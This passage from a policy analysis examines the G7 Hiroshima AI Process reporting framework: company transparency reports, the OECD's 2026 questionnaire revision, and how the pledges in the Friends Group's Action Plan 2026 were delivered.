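The weakest area was action 7, which covers ways to identify AI-generated content. Most organisations tell users somewhere that they are dealing with AI, but watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools "remain limited beyond some large firms", according to an OECD press release (2025).

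These findings are more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of how well companies manage risk, because a large company can employ people to write a good report as well as to run good tests. This may partly explain why large firms appeared more advanced.

In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. He also found that the organisations often cited European Union law as an influence on their policies. Some of the practices in the reports may therefore owe more to binding EU rules than to the voluntary Hiroshima code.

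The organisations themselves had plenty of suggestions, which the OECD passed on:

- a simpler form with some fixed answer options
- separate tracks for developers, for deployers (organisations that put other people's AI to use) and for research bodies
- a shared glossary
- an annual update of the questions to cover new risks
- regular workshops, and a logo for participants

They also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, which they thought could punish honesty and put organisations off taking part.

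### Why the reports differ so much

Ema and colleagues had met the same objection some months earlier. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven Japanese companies and four American ones, for about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most of them had drafted the reports. The researchers then invited them to a meeting with officials and academics at the University of Tokyo, where some participants protested when shown a sample ranking.

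The interviews help explain why reports on the same 39 questions have so little in common. Some companies wrote for the G7 and the OECD, and others for regulators, business customers, the general public or their own staff. Many interviewees found the intent of some questions unclear. They did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company, or how much detail to give. Others thought this vagueness had helped, because a strict definition might have excluded organisations working on newer kinds of system, such as AI agents.

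Ema and colleagues advised against separate questionnaires for different readers because these would make the scheme less flexible and less coherent. They proposed instead that each organisation state at the top of its report whom it is mainly writing for. This would take companies almost no effort, but it would explain the differences between reports without reducing them.

The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system gave companies little help because it covers most ordinary AI systems. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD uses the term for machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This breadth explains how a South Korean preparatory school came to publish a report alongside those of Google and OpenAI, under a Code that the G7 wrote for the world's most advanced systems.

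### What the Brookings study added

Bogen and colleagues published the most critical of the three studies on 21 January 2026, although they support the scheme. They read all 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it, and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They sought out policymakers, researchers and companies that had not filed reports, whereas the OECD and the Tokyo researchers had relied on organisations that had filed them.

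The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third linked heavily to other documents, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find a general policy from one and a test of a single product from the other.

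Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions, because "Does your organization do X?" can be answered with a yes and a general paragraph. For example, when asked about privacy, companies confirmed that they had privacy policies but wrote little about how they hide personal details in training data.

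They also noticed that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more. These companies pointed to documents they had written for other purposes and could change at any time.

About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels for people interested in the subject, so awareness among ordinary business users of AI is probably lower.

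The authors' recommendations would make the reports more specific:

- questions suited to an organisation's size and role, with some fixed answers and some measurements
- sample answers that show what good reporting looks like
- answers in the report itself, with an explanation next to every link
- a note on which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and with what result
- a distinction between current practices and plans
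- access for organisations from every Friends Group country

They also suggested a shorter form for organisations that would struggle with the full one, and new reports after a major change or incident instead of on a fixed date. They acknowledged that more demanding questions may deter smaller companies. The OECD had to choose between more demanding questions and wider participation when it revised the questionnaire. The version it launched on 28 May 2026 is meant above all to bring in more organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones (OECD, 2026).

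The study has some links to the companies it describes. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, one of the authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared, and the authors thank Amanda Craig, a Microsoft policy director, for her feedback. Craig also praises the framework in the OECD's press release of September 2025. These links don't seem to have softened the study's findings much, since it is more critical of large developers than the OECD's paper is. They may have made its authors more willing to improve the scheme than to question whether it should remain voluntary.

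### Two answers about incidents

In part 4 of the questionnaire, the OECD asks whether and how an organisation shares information about incidents involving advanced AI systems with others "as appropriate", and whether it also reports the incidents publicly. Of all the questions on the form, these come closest to testing action 4 of the Code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

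In one answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the OECD's website, Anthropic refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its own website. It adds that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it has signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The answer itself does not make clear whether Anthropic reports incidents to the public.

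OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fuller answer. OpenAI replies "yes" and lists four channels: direct contact with customers, partners and researchers; legally required disclosures; public posts about incidents "with broader impact"; and voluntary projects with other organisations. It weighs transparency against security and confidentiality when deciding how much to disclose. Under a neighbouring question, OpenAI says it logs significant incidents, looks for their root causes and keeps the records for audits.

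In these answers, both companies say they share information, OpenAI reports having an internal procedure, and Anthropic reports having a formal agreement with other developers. Neither company says what it counts as an incident, how many there were in the previous year, how quickly anyone outside heard about them, or who decides that an incident is serious enough for a public post. Neither describes a single case. Both also answered "yes" to the fixed-choice question on using incident reports, which is equally uninformative.

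Such a reader could look at other sources, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, did for Anthropic in November 2025. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records "No information found" on a framework for reporting serious incidents. The institute did find two substantial reports from that year on misuse of Claude, with real cases, and a promise to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than the company's second safety level provides. Anthropic had therefore published much more about misuse than its answer to the OECD suggests.

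The two companies differ more sharply on testing. OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested its GPT-4o model before release, some over several months. It names the independent testing organisations METR and Apollo and the American and British AI safety institutes as partners. Anthropic's whole answer is one sentence that directs the reader to its Transparency Hub.

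OpenAI's numbers measure effort. They do not show what the testers found or what result would have stopped the release, so they do not establish that OpenAI tests more carefully than Anthropic. Anthropic also states elsewhere in its report that its public documents contain its evaluation and red-teaming results, and it refers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison shows how differently the companies treated the exercise. In more than 30 of its 39 answers, Anthropic only refers readers to other pages. Its report is 10 pages long, against 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Only a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees filed a shorter one. Anthropic updates its hub with each new model, so someone who follows the references today may find different text from what was there in April 2025. The OECD checks that links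 work, but this does not detect changes to the text.

### Can voluntary reports protect rights?

The first reports were already available when CAIDP wrote to the G7 leaders on 2 June 2025. It called them "a meaningful step" towards accountability but objected to the idea that voluntary reporting could be enough. It called for enforceable laws and made four other demands. Governments should ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. They should prohibit AI that violates human rights and require operators to shut down systems that evade human control. They should guarantee transparency, human oversight and a right to contest decisions wherever AI affects people's rights. They should also adopt the recommendations of the G7's data protection authorities.

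When an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs to know why and needs somebody with the power to change the decision. A company's report under the framework can describe its ethics committee, but no such report could meet either need.

Defenders of reporting mostly argue that it changes companies from within. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promotes the same benefits on its website, in *Reporting Framework*. This is plausible, because an employee who has to explain publicly how the company handles incidents must first find out how it does so.

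The evidence that reporting makes companies more disciplined is mixed, and it comes from the people who prepared the reports. Many of those interviewed by Ema and colleagues described better coordination, but some had mainly rearranged information that was already public. Reporting is unlikely to have brought much new discipline to those companies. Nobody has yet compared a company's practices before and after it filed, or compared filers with similar companies that did not file.

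Defenders also argue that the reports give everyone common reference points. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, said in September 2025 that voluntary reporting could spread good practice and "reduce regulatory fragmentation", meaning differences in rules between countries. Craig added that it could streamline companies' reporting. These would be real gains, especially for a customer choosing a supplier or an official drafting a law. But the Brookings study found the reports hard to compare, and the participants' resistance to ranking suggests that some companies want them to stay hard to compare.

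That resistance is reasonable. If a newspaper ranked the reports, a company that openly described a weakness would do worse than one that hid it in vague language, and every company would learn to write vaguely. But without comparison, a company with excellent practices gains little from revealing them. This problem is central because the framework relies on reputation to reward good conduct. Independent audits would ease it, since an auditor could catch a company that concealed its weaknesses, but they would also make reporting slower and more expensive. Ema and colleagues would prefer to keep audits separate from the framework.

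CAIDP has the stronger case on rights. The questionnaire covers privacy more directly than any other right, yet Bogen and colleagues found the answers about it too general. The G7 itself describes the Code as something to follow while governments prepare fuller rules, which supports CAIDP's view of what should come next.

The reports still have some use in the meantime, because they are dated public statements that outsiders can compare with what a company later does. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large buyers of AI take good reports into account when they award contracts or funding. That would give companies a financial reason to answer the questions properly, though it would not give the rejected loan applicant any new rights.

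## The 2026 revision of the reporting framework

The OECD announced a pilot of the revised questionnaire in Tokyo on 15 March 2026 and launched the finished version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, less than eleven weeks later. In a March notice on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page, the OECD had already promised the new version "shortly", so officials had probably settled most of the design before anyone tested it.

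Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot, according to the OECD (2026). They included model developers, which train AI models; application developers, which build products on those models; and deployers. Individual experts also commented. The OECD's launch announcement does not name the countries or give the number of testers.

The launch took place at an event run by Tech7, a technology industry group, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under France's presidency. The ministers commended the new version and noted "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. At that point the broader engagement had only been promised, and the register still held only the 25 reports from the first round.

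### What changed, and why

Version 2.0 has the same seven sections but 31 numbered questions instead of 39. The most visible change is the return of multiple-choice tick boxes, which the OECD used in its 2024 pilot and then replaced with open text boxes. The companies that filled in the text boxes asked for fixed options.

Organisations now begin by selecting their role or roles, and the OECD marks each question with the roles for which it recommends an answer. In the first round, many had faced questions better suited to other kinds of organisation. Bogen and colleagues found that firms selling software to other businesses saw little relevance in questions about training data, and that niche providers often knew little about the models they had bought from others. Some specialised firms thought the exercise was meant for makers of foundation models.

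The sorting mainly helps deployers, who can skip nine of the 31 questions. Model developers and application developers can skip one each. Oddly, the OECD does not recommend that deployers answer the question on exchanging reports of incidents and vulnerabilities with outsiders. By its own definition, deployers typically have day-to-day control of an application, so they will often be the first to see it fail. They still have to explain how they record incidents and learn from them.

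The OECD says the new version is simpler for small and medium-sized firms, but it did not write a separate form for them. A small company can now tick boxes where it once had to write short essays. A firm that rents its AI from a larger supplier can tick a box to indicate that the supplier is contractually responsible for security. Firms can also save a half-finished form, which testers in the 2024 pilot could not do.

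The revised form is not obviously shorter than the old one. Its 31 questions have 43 lettered follow-ups, many of which require a written answer. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* gives a completion time of three to four hours, but this estimate seems to be for the old form, since the instructions mention only yes-or-no and open-ended questions. Better figures may follow, because the OECD now invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance.

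Small firms may find some of the Code's actions harder than reporting on them. A Canadian government toolkit identifies three as especially difficult for small firms: assessing risks, watching for problems after release, and taking part in technical standards. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises the toolkit in its June 2026 guide for organisations preparing a report. Tick boxes make it easier for a small firm to describe its work on these actions, but they don't shorten the work.

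Nearly every question now has a field for tools and metrics, where organisations can name entries from the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose new ones. This partly addresses the complaint that the first reports were hard to verify, because readers can look up the benchmarks an organisation names, although the OECD does not ask for the scores.

The main new subject is AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with some independence, for example by using software tools. The 2025 questions did not mention them. The OECD now asks whether an organisation develops or deploys agents and how it controls them. The answer options include limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. An organisation can also tick "Not currently implemented", a type of option that few other questions on the form offer. Elsewhere the OECD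 asks about risks from agents that interact with each other, ways to interrupt an agent, and whether users learn that an agent is buying things or sending messages for them.

Two smaller additions cover testing in under-represented languages and publishing statistics about AI use. Both come from commitments AI companies made at the Delhi summit in February.

### One old question and its replacement

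The questions on testing show what the OECD gained and what it gave up. On the old form, the OECD told organisations to "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to decide whether a system is fit to leave development. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces this with two items:

- a list of 17 practices to tick, among them internal red teaming, red teaming by independent outsiders, public benchmarks and automated monitoring, with a question on whether a national AI safety institute took part
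- a written answer on how the organisation decides to release a model or system, covering who has the authority, what evidence they need, who must approve and which safeguards must be in place

In 2025, OpenAI answered the old question by describing how outside red teamers from 29 countries had worked on versions of GPT-4o at different stages of training. The revised framework replaces most of that answer with a checkbox. A company that hired two outside testers for an afternoon could tick the same box, and neither company has to describe its testing further.

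The checklist still makes omissions easier to spot. Under the old form, a company could write three paragraphs about testing without mentioning that no outsider had taken part. Now readers can see this from the empty box for independent red teaming. Researchers can also count the ticked boxes across all the reports, which they could not do with written answers.

The written question on release decisions is a clear improvement. Bogen and colleagues had suggested asking who decides in high-risk situations, and a company's commercial interest in going ahead is strongest just before a release. An answer that names the person who can stop a launch would be more useful than most of what the first reports contained.

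The OECD replaced the yes-or-no question on incidents with an open one. It now asks how organisations use incident reports to find new problems, update their risk assessments and trigger corrections. It also asks what kind of information they share, through which channels and with whom. It still does not ask how many incidents there were or how soon outsiders heard about them.

The revised questions again mention biological weapons, which were dropped after the 2024 pilot, as an example. A company can tick a box to say it has set capability thresholds for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or advanced autonomy. Because a single box covers all of these, a developer with a threshold for cyberattacks alone could tick it. The OECD also asks for a written explanation of how the organisation decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", where a careful reader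 could find the gap.

A few of the checkboxes provide little information. Among the safeguards for lawful use of training data, a company can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. Both terms come from American arguments about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A reader who sees either box ticked learns the company's legal position but not what it does to protect authors.

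### Who pledged to report

At the launch, the OECD announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new form. The communications ministry put the number at 57. The OECD's launch list does not include the organisations' size or country, so the breakdown below is estimated from 55 of the names.

At least five of the 55 train their own large general-purpose models: OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Of these five, only OpenAI has models that clearly rank among the strongest available. Several others, such as Preferred Networks, train smaller models. Most of the rest build applications or use AI in another business, as the online fashion retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP do.

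About 25 of the 55 organisations are recognisably large, and most of the other 30 seem to be start-ups or small firms. That would be a big change from the first round, in which Bogen and colleagues counted 18 of the 24 organisations as large, three as medium-sized and three as having fewer than ten employees.

More than half of the pledgers appear to be French, including Mistral AI, Capgemini and many start-ups. This is probably because France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris, where pledging was an easy way for a company to get some publicity.

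### Who has reported since

The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next analysis. Its register lists 31 reports with a publication date of 2 October, 16 labelled as second quarter and 15 as third quarter. The 16 second-quarter reports almost certainly arrived on time. The other 15 could have arrived later in September, so between 16 and 31 reports met the deadline. The number is probably close to 31, since the OECD published them all together a month after the deadline.

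Four more reports followed in November, for a total of 35.

| Country | First round, 2025 | 2026, up to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Sixteen of the 35 reports came from organisations that had also taken part in the first round, and 19 came from new ones. Almost all of the net growth came from France. Britain and Italy still have no reports.

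The May list of pledges was a poor guide to which of the leading developers would report. Anthropic is not on the list but has filed a report, which is labelled second quarter, while the OpenAI and Microsoft reports are labelled third quarter. Google very probably filed too, judging by an American entry in the register that matches the one for its 2025 report. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged, but neither had a 2026 report in the register by 30 November.

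Only 20 of the 55 pledgers had filed by the end of November. Ten of the 15 that had reported in the first round did so again, but only ten of the 40 newcomers filed. The newcomers may have found the form harder than they expected, or had less reason to finish it once the launch was over. Those that have not filed can still keep their pledges, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and the September date applied only to the analysis.

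The analysis does not appear to have been published yet. The OECD still calls it the "next analytical review" on its current page. The first review came out about five months after the main group of reports, and a similar interval would put the second in early 2027.

### Wider participation or more detail

Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, argued at the launch that a broad range of reports would help industries and firms of all sizes adopt AI. This aim is reasonable because a hospital or bank usually buys AI from an application developer, and until now it could find few reports from such companies. The new form also fits the Japanese government's interest in social deployment better than the old one.

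But the Code was written with the most advanced systems in mind, which only a handful of companies develop. If the framework does little to make those companies more open, more reports from consultancies and start-ups will not make up for it.

Wider participation has not so far driven the leading developers away. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and, very probably, Google have all reported twice, and Cohere has joined them. Amazon's absence is the main loss. The danger is that leading developers can now write very little. Companies can tick boxes and add links on the new form, and the OECD explicitly asks for links in several places, although Bogen and colleagues had advised putting the answers in the report itself.

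Version 2.0 also has no general field for outside audits or for separating current practices from plans, two of their other proposals. The register is of limited use for comparison because visitors can search it by keyword, country and reporting period but cannot filter by role or size.

The OECD could have avoided much of this trade-off. Once organisations state their role, it can ask model developers harder questions without burdening a ten-person start-up. It could ask them for test results, for example, or for the number of serious incidents in the past year. In version 2.0, however, it uses the roles mostly to let deployers skip questions. Only one of the 31 questions is for model developers alone, and it concerns the sources of their training data.

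## The pledges in the Action Plan 2026

Japan presented the Action Plan 2026 at the end of the Tokyo meeting. Most of the participating organisations chose what to offer and described it in their own words, whereas companies filling in the OECD's form answer questions that the OECD wrote. The pledges therefore vary widely, and the eight-page document includes both a half-day seminar and a ten-billion-dollar investment target.

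### Five project lines and 26 leaders

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group divided the plan into two parts, AI governance and social deployment, which match the themes of the meeting. AI governance has three project lines and social deployment has two. Two of the five lines contain two activities each, so the plan has seven activities, each with named leaders.

| Part | Project line | Activity | Leaders |
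|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | OECD AI Principles and reporting framework | workshops | OECD, communications ministry, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Governance | Capacity building and information sharing | seminars, roundtables and practical sessions | 13, including Egypt, Singapore, Adobe, Google and SaferAI |
| Governance | Capacity building and information sharing | information on websites | 10, including Anthropic, Fujitsu, KDDI and Salesforce |
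| Governance | Interoperability | studies comparing sets of AI rules | communications ministry, Singapore, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Deployment | Sharing knowledge | use cases and policies, mainly on websites | 12, including Microsoft, NTT and OpenAI |
| Deployment | Building AI capabilities | AI Academy courses | World Bank, communications ministry |
| Deployment | Building AI capabilities | programmes for young people | four, including Microsoft and Japan's aid agency |

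Twenty-six organisations lead at least one of the seven activities. The communications ministry leads five and Microsoft leads four. "Leading" often means little more than taking part. For example, ten organisations jointly lead the sharing of information on websites, and each just publishes on its own site.

Of the 66 member governments, only Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand lead projects in the plan, although Thailand's entry lists Britain's foreign ministry as co-host of a workshop. Several large partners, including Amazon, IBM, NEC, SoftBank and Infosys, are missing from the plan.

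Twenty of the 26 leaders describe their work in an annex, usually in one short paragraph. The six that do not are the OECD, Japan's communications ministry, the World Bank, Egypt's communications ministry, OpenAI and the Japanese internet company Rakuten. The OECD and the World Bank did present projects during the meeting. The plan lists Egypt's ministry, OpenAI and Rakuten without describing what they will do.

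Thirteen organisations are listed as leaders of the seminars and roundtables, but only six describe such an event in their annex entries: Singapore, Adobe, the Asian Productivity Organization, CAIDP, ISACA and SaferAI. The entries for Anthropic and Google, which are also on the list, mention no seminar.

### Voluntary, for one year

The members promise to work on the plan "on a voluntary basis". The plan is an unsigned statement of intent, and a government or company would not break any rule by doing nothing. The text is written in the name of "we, the Friends Group", although 32 of the 66 members had sent nobody to Tokyo.

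The plan has no end date beyond the year in its title. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the projects as voluntary initiatives for "the coming year", and the ministry's Japanese summary also gives a one-year term. The term therefore runs until about the middle of March 2027.

The plan has no budget, no group-wide targets and no review procedure. The members say only that they will share it in "coming international discussions". In its release, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promised to implement the plan with the group and its partners, but did not say who would check the results or when. The OECD's reporting framework is also voluntary, but it requires organisations to file again every year to stay listed.

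Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also did not quickly set up a place where the public could follow progress. In April 2026, the newest item on its English news page for the Hiroshima AI Process was a year old.

### Sorting the 20 entries

Three questions help to separate promises from descriptions. Is the activity new, meaning that it had not yet happened or did not yet exist on 16 March 2026? Does it have a date? Does the entry include an event or product specific enough for an outsider to check whether the organisation delivered it? The answers below are based on the wording of the entries, and a few are debatable.

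| Organisation | What it offers | New? | Date? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | seminar on content credentials | yes | second half of 2026 | yes |
| Asian Productivity Organization | podcasts, panels, summit, internships | mostly | October or November 2026 for the summit | yes |
| Fayston Preparatory School | working paper comparing frameworks | yes | 2026 | yes |
| SaferAI | workshop on risk modelling | yes | first half of 2026 | yes |
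| CAIDP | resource page, webinar, newsletter items | yes | no | yes |
| ISACA | roundtable on professional skills | yes | no | yes |
| Salesforce | updated report, resource hub | yes | only "soon" | yes |
| Singapore | mapping of AI rules, workshop, sharing session | yes | no | yes |
| Thailand | second workshop on an OECD toolkit | yes | no | yes |
| Japan's aid agency | larger online course, joint research | partly | 2026 | partly |
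| UN Development Programme | help for governments, investment in Africa | partly | 2026 and 2035 | partly |
| GPAI centres | student groups in developing countries | partly | no | partly |
| Fujitsu | research on risk and security | partly | no | no |
| NTT | lessons from governing AI in its own group | partly | no | no |
| Anthropic | existing publications | no | no | nothing new to check |
| Autodesk | existing principles and product information | no | no | nothing new to check |
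| Business Software Alliance | existing policy agenda | no | no | nothing new to check |
| Google | existing documentation and general aims | no | no | nothing new to check |
| KDDI | existing website on AI security | no | no | nothing new to check |
| Microsoft | existing publications and courses | no | no | nothing new to check |

Nine entries contain a pledge that is both new and checkable, but only four of those give a date. Six entries contain no new pledges. The entry from Autodesk, which makes design software, lists what the company has already achieved.

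The entries marked "partly" mostly extend older work. For example, the GPAI centres want to help set up student communities abroad, modelled on an existing project in Japan. According to NICT, students in that project presented their results online on 18 March 2026, two days after the plan came out. NTT promises to share what it has learned from applying AI rules across nearly 1,000 group companies, but does not say where or in what form.

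The companies promised least. Of the nine in the annex, only Adobe and Salesforce offer anything both new and checkable. The other seven new and checkable entries come from two governments, an intergovernmental body, a school and three non-profits. One likely reason is that large companies have more finished material to point to, and lawyers who are wary of commitments. A small non-profit also gains more than Google would from running an event under the name of a G7 initiative.

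### Four entries in detail

Anthropic's entry has three elements. The company maintains its Transparency Hub, which contains system cards and safety test results. It publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks AI adoption across industries and regions. It also publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous, and reports through the OECD's framework on how it applies the policy.

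All of this existed before the Tokyo meeting. Anthropic's first report to the OECD mostly points to the Transparency Hub, so a reader who follows the annex's references will reach the hub twice. The entry has some value as a promise to continue, because outsiders would notice if the hub disappeared. Anthropic also filed a second report in 2026. But it would probably have done these things without the plan, and it would fail to deliver only if it took down its own pages.

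Adobe proposes a seminar on content credentials in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, open to people in person or online. Content credentials are records of where an image or video came from and how it has been edited. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe helped to found. Software binds the record to the file cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Adobe wants to show practical uses together with other C2PA members such as Sony, Nikon, Canon and Microsoft.

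Adobe's choice of subject is useful because the OECD had found that labelling AI-generated content was the weakest area in the first company reports. The entry also gives a format, a topic, likely participants and a deadline. Its weak point is the opening phrase "We propose to organize", which leaves Adobe free to drop the idea if nobody takes it up. The seminar would also promote a standard in which Adobe has a commercial interest, although many companies that compete with each other use it.

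SaferAI, a French risk management non-profit, promised to hold a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling the large-scale risks that the most advanced AI poses to society. In risk modelling, researchers map the steps by which a danger could lead to harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used this method.

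In a simplified example with invented numbers, criminals try to attack a country's power companies 100 times a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting into a network. Those that get in have a 20% chance of reaching the control systems, and those that reach them have a 5% chance of causing a blackout. The expected number of blackouts is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If an AI model doubles the chance of getting in, the expected number of blackouts doubles.

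Nobody has good data for most of these percentages. A model that helps with the first step may also help with the next two, and then the risk would grow much faster. SaferAI wanted academics and governance researchers to make progress on open questions in the field. This is the only entry in the annex devoted to large-scale risks from the most advanced systems, the kind the G7 listed at the start of its Code of Conduct.

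The pledges from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) contain the largest figures. In 2026 it will help more than 20 countries prepare for AI and write national strategies, and share safety tools from 17 organisations. Its AI Hub will support 14 governments with computing power and training in Africa. UNDP also promises to raise $10 billion, which is supposed to create 40 million jobs and add $1 trillion to GDP by 2035.

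These figures come from the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP and the African Development Bank announced in Nairobi five weeks before the plan. According to TechAfrica News (2026), the partners originally said they would "seek" to mobilise "up to" $10 billion and create "up to" 40 million jobs. The trillion dollars is an estimate of how much Africa's GDP could rise over the same period, according to AlgeriaTech. The annex drops "up to", presents the aim as a promise, and omits the development bank and the private investors.

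The targets also warrant caution because they are large relative to the investment. Ten billion dollars divided by 40 million jobs is $250 per job, and each dollar invested would have to add $100 to GDP. This is conceivable only if the money leads to much larger spending by others, which would make it very hard to tell in 2035 which jobs resulted from the initiative. The target date is also eight years after the plan ends.

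The smaller figures would be easier to check, but UNDP does not name the countries or organisations. The AI Hub and the safety programme are also older than the plan. UNDP had already presented them in *African entrepreneurs are redefining how AI can drive sustainable development*.

### Delivery up to December 2026

By early December 2026 the plan had run for almost nine months. No official progress report seems to have appeared, so the evidence consists of what the organisations themselves have published. In the table, "no public record found" means that no announcement was found, not that the organisation broke its promise. A pledge would count as "not done" only on firmer evidence, such as a cancellation, and no pledge in the table meets that standard.

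| Pledge | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIDP: resource page | no date | done |
| CAIDP: webinar | no date | no public record found |
| Asian Productivity Organization: podcast | "bi-weekly" | running, with a monthly schedule |
| Asian Productivity Organization: three panels | 2026 | two held by the end of July |
| Asian Productivity Organization: internships | no date | pilot planned in Indonesia |
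| Asian Productivity Organization: summit | October or November | no public record found, deadline passed |
| SaferAI: workshop | end of June | no public record found, deadline passed |
| Adobe: seminar | end of December | no public record found, deadline not yet passed |
| Various: knowledge on websites | March 2027 | available, but mostly older than the plan |

CAIDP has delivered the clearest result. By June 2026 it had published a web page with a timeline of the Hiroshima AI Process, the main documents and summaries of both Tokyo meetings. The page was a better guide to recent events for English-speaking readers than the ministry's news page. CAIDP also used it to repeat its view that voluntary commitments are not enough to protect human rights, so the plan has helped to publicise a criticism of the whole approach. The page did not mention the promised webinar.

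The Asian Productivity Organization (APO), an intergovernmental body in Tokyo, has the most elaborate programme in the annex and has carried out a good part of it. Google vice-president Wilson White recorded an episode of its podcast on the day the plan came out, according to the APO's *APO Hosts GAIA Podcast with Google VP of Government Affairs* (2026). His episode appears to be the sixth on the programme's website, so the series had probably started before the plan. The plan calls the podcast "bi-weekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks, but the APO's *APO Genuine AI Action (GAIA)* promises only monthly episodes.

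The APO had scheduled its three panels for May, June and August, but the second took place on 30 July, in a University of Tokyo hall. According to the University of Tokyo's *Building AI Readiness* (2026), speakers from Canada, South Korea and Japan discussed what a country needs to be ready for AI, including the ability to test advanced systems, and the risks of models that anyone can download. The APO had chosen Indonesia as the first country for the internships, but it did not report that any student had started work there.

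The summit is more doubtful. The plan places it in Tokyo in October or November, with the United Nations University as partner. At the end of July the organisers were still preparing what the Asian Productivity Organization (APO) called a "proposed" summit in *APO GAIA Advances International Cooperation on AI Readiness, Safety, and Talent Development* (2026), and the programme's website gave the date only as "late 2026". The hosts would want publicity for a summit for "global AI leaders", so if it had taken place by the end of November, some trace would be easy to find. The APO has more likely postponed or dropped it than held it without publicity.

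The same reasoning is much weaker for SaferAI's workshop, because researchers often hold such meetings by invitation and publish nothing. Two related events were held or planned in the first half of the year, but neither fits the description of a workshop where academics work on unsolved problems. AI Safety Connect hosted a SaferAI session on risk modelling in New Delhi on 18 February, but this came before the plan and gave an overview of SaferAI's own work. SaferAI staff were also due to explain their methods in an online talk for BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI* advertised the talk partly as a way to hear about open jobs.

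Adobe still has until the end of December to meet its pledge. It took part in a content authenticity summit in Singapore earlier in the year, where Canon also showed cameras that use the C2PA standard, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the Singapore Content Authenticity Summit 2026*. That was too early for the promised dates. A summit on the same standard, planned for Tokyo on 13 October, fits them much better, but the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union was the host, with support from the BBC and others, according to *Media Provenance Summit Tokyo 2026*, a page by the news industry standards body IPTC. Adobe may have decided that another seminar was unnecessary.

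The OECD has no entry in the annex, but it leads the first project line. It planned a two-hour online event for 2 June on its AI policy toolkit and the reporting framework. The OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* announces the event as part of the programme around the organisation's annual ministerial meeting. The event would cover the subject of the promised workshops, although a livestream gives governments less practice than a workshop would.

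The pledges to share knowledge on websites are the easiest to keep. KDDI's portal on AI security was already online in March, as were Autodesk's more than 40 "transparency cards", which briefly describe the AI in its products. The members did not promise a common website for all this material.

Some follow-up has taken place despite the lack of a formal review. Yukio Teramura, who heads the ministry's Hiroshima AI Process secretariat, visited the Asian Productivity Organization (APO) in April to discuss its programme, according to the APO's *APO Secretariat and Japan’s Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications Collaborate* (2026). He also spoke at its July briefing. He may have had similar conversations with other leaders, but any results are not public.

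### Is a list of existing work worth having?

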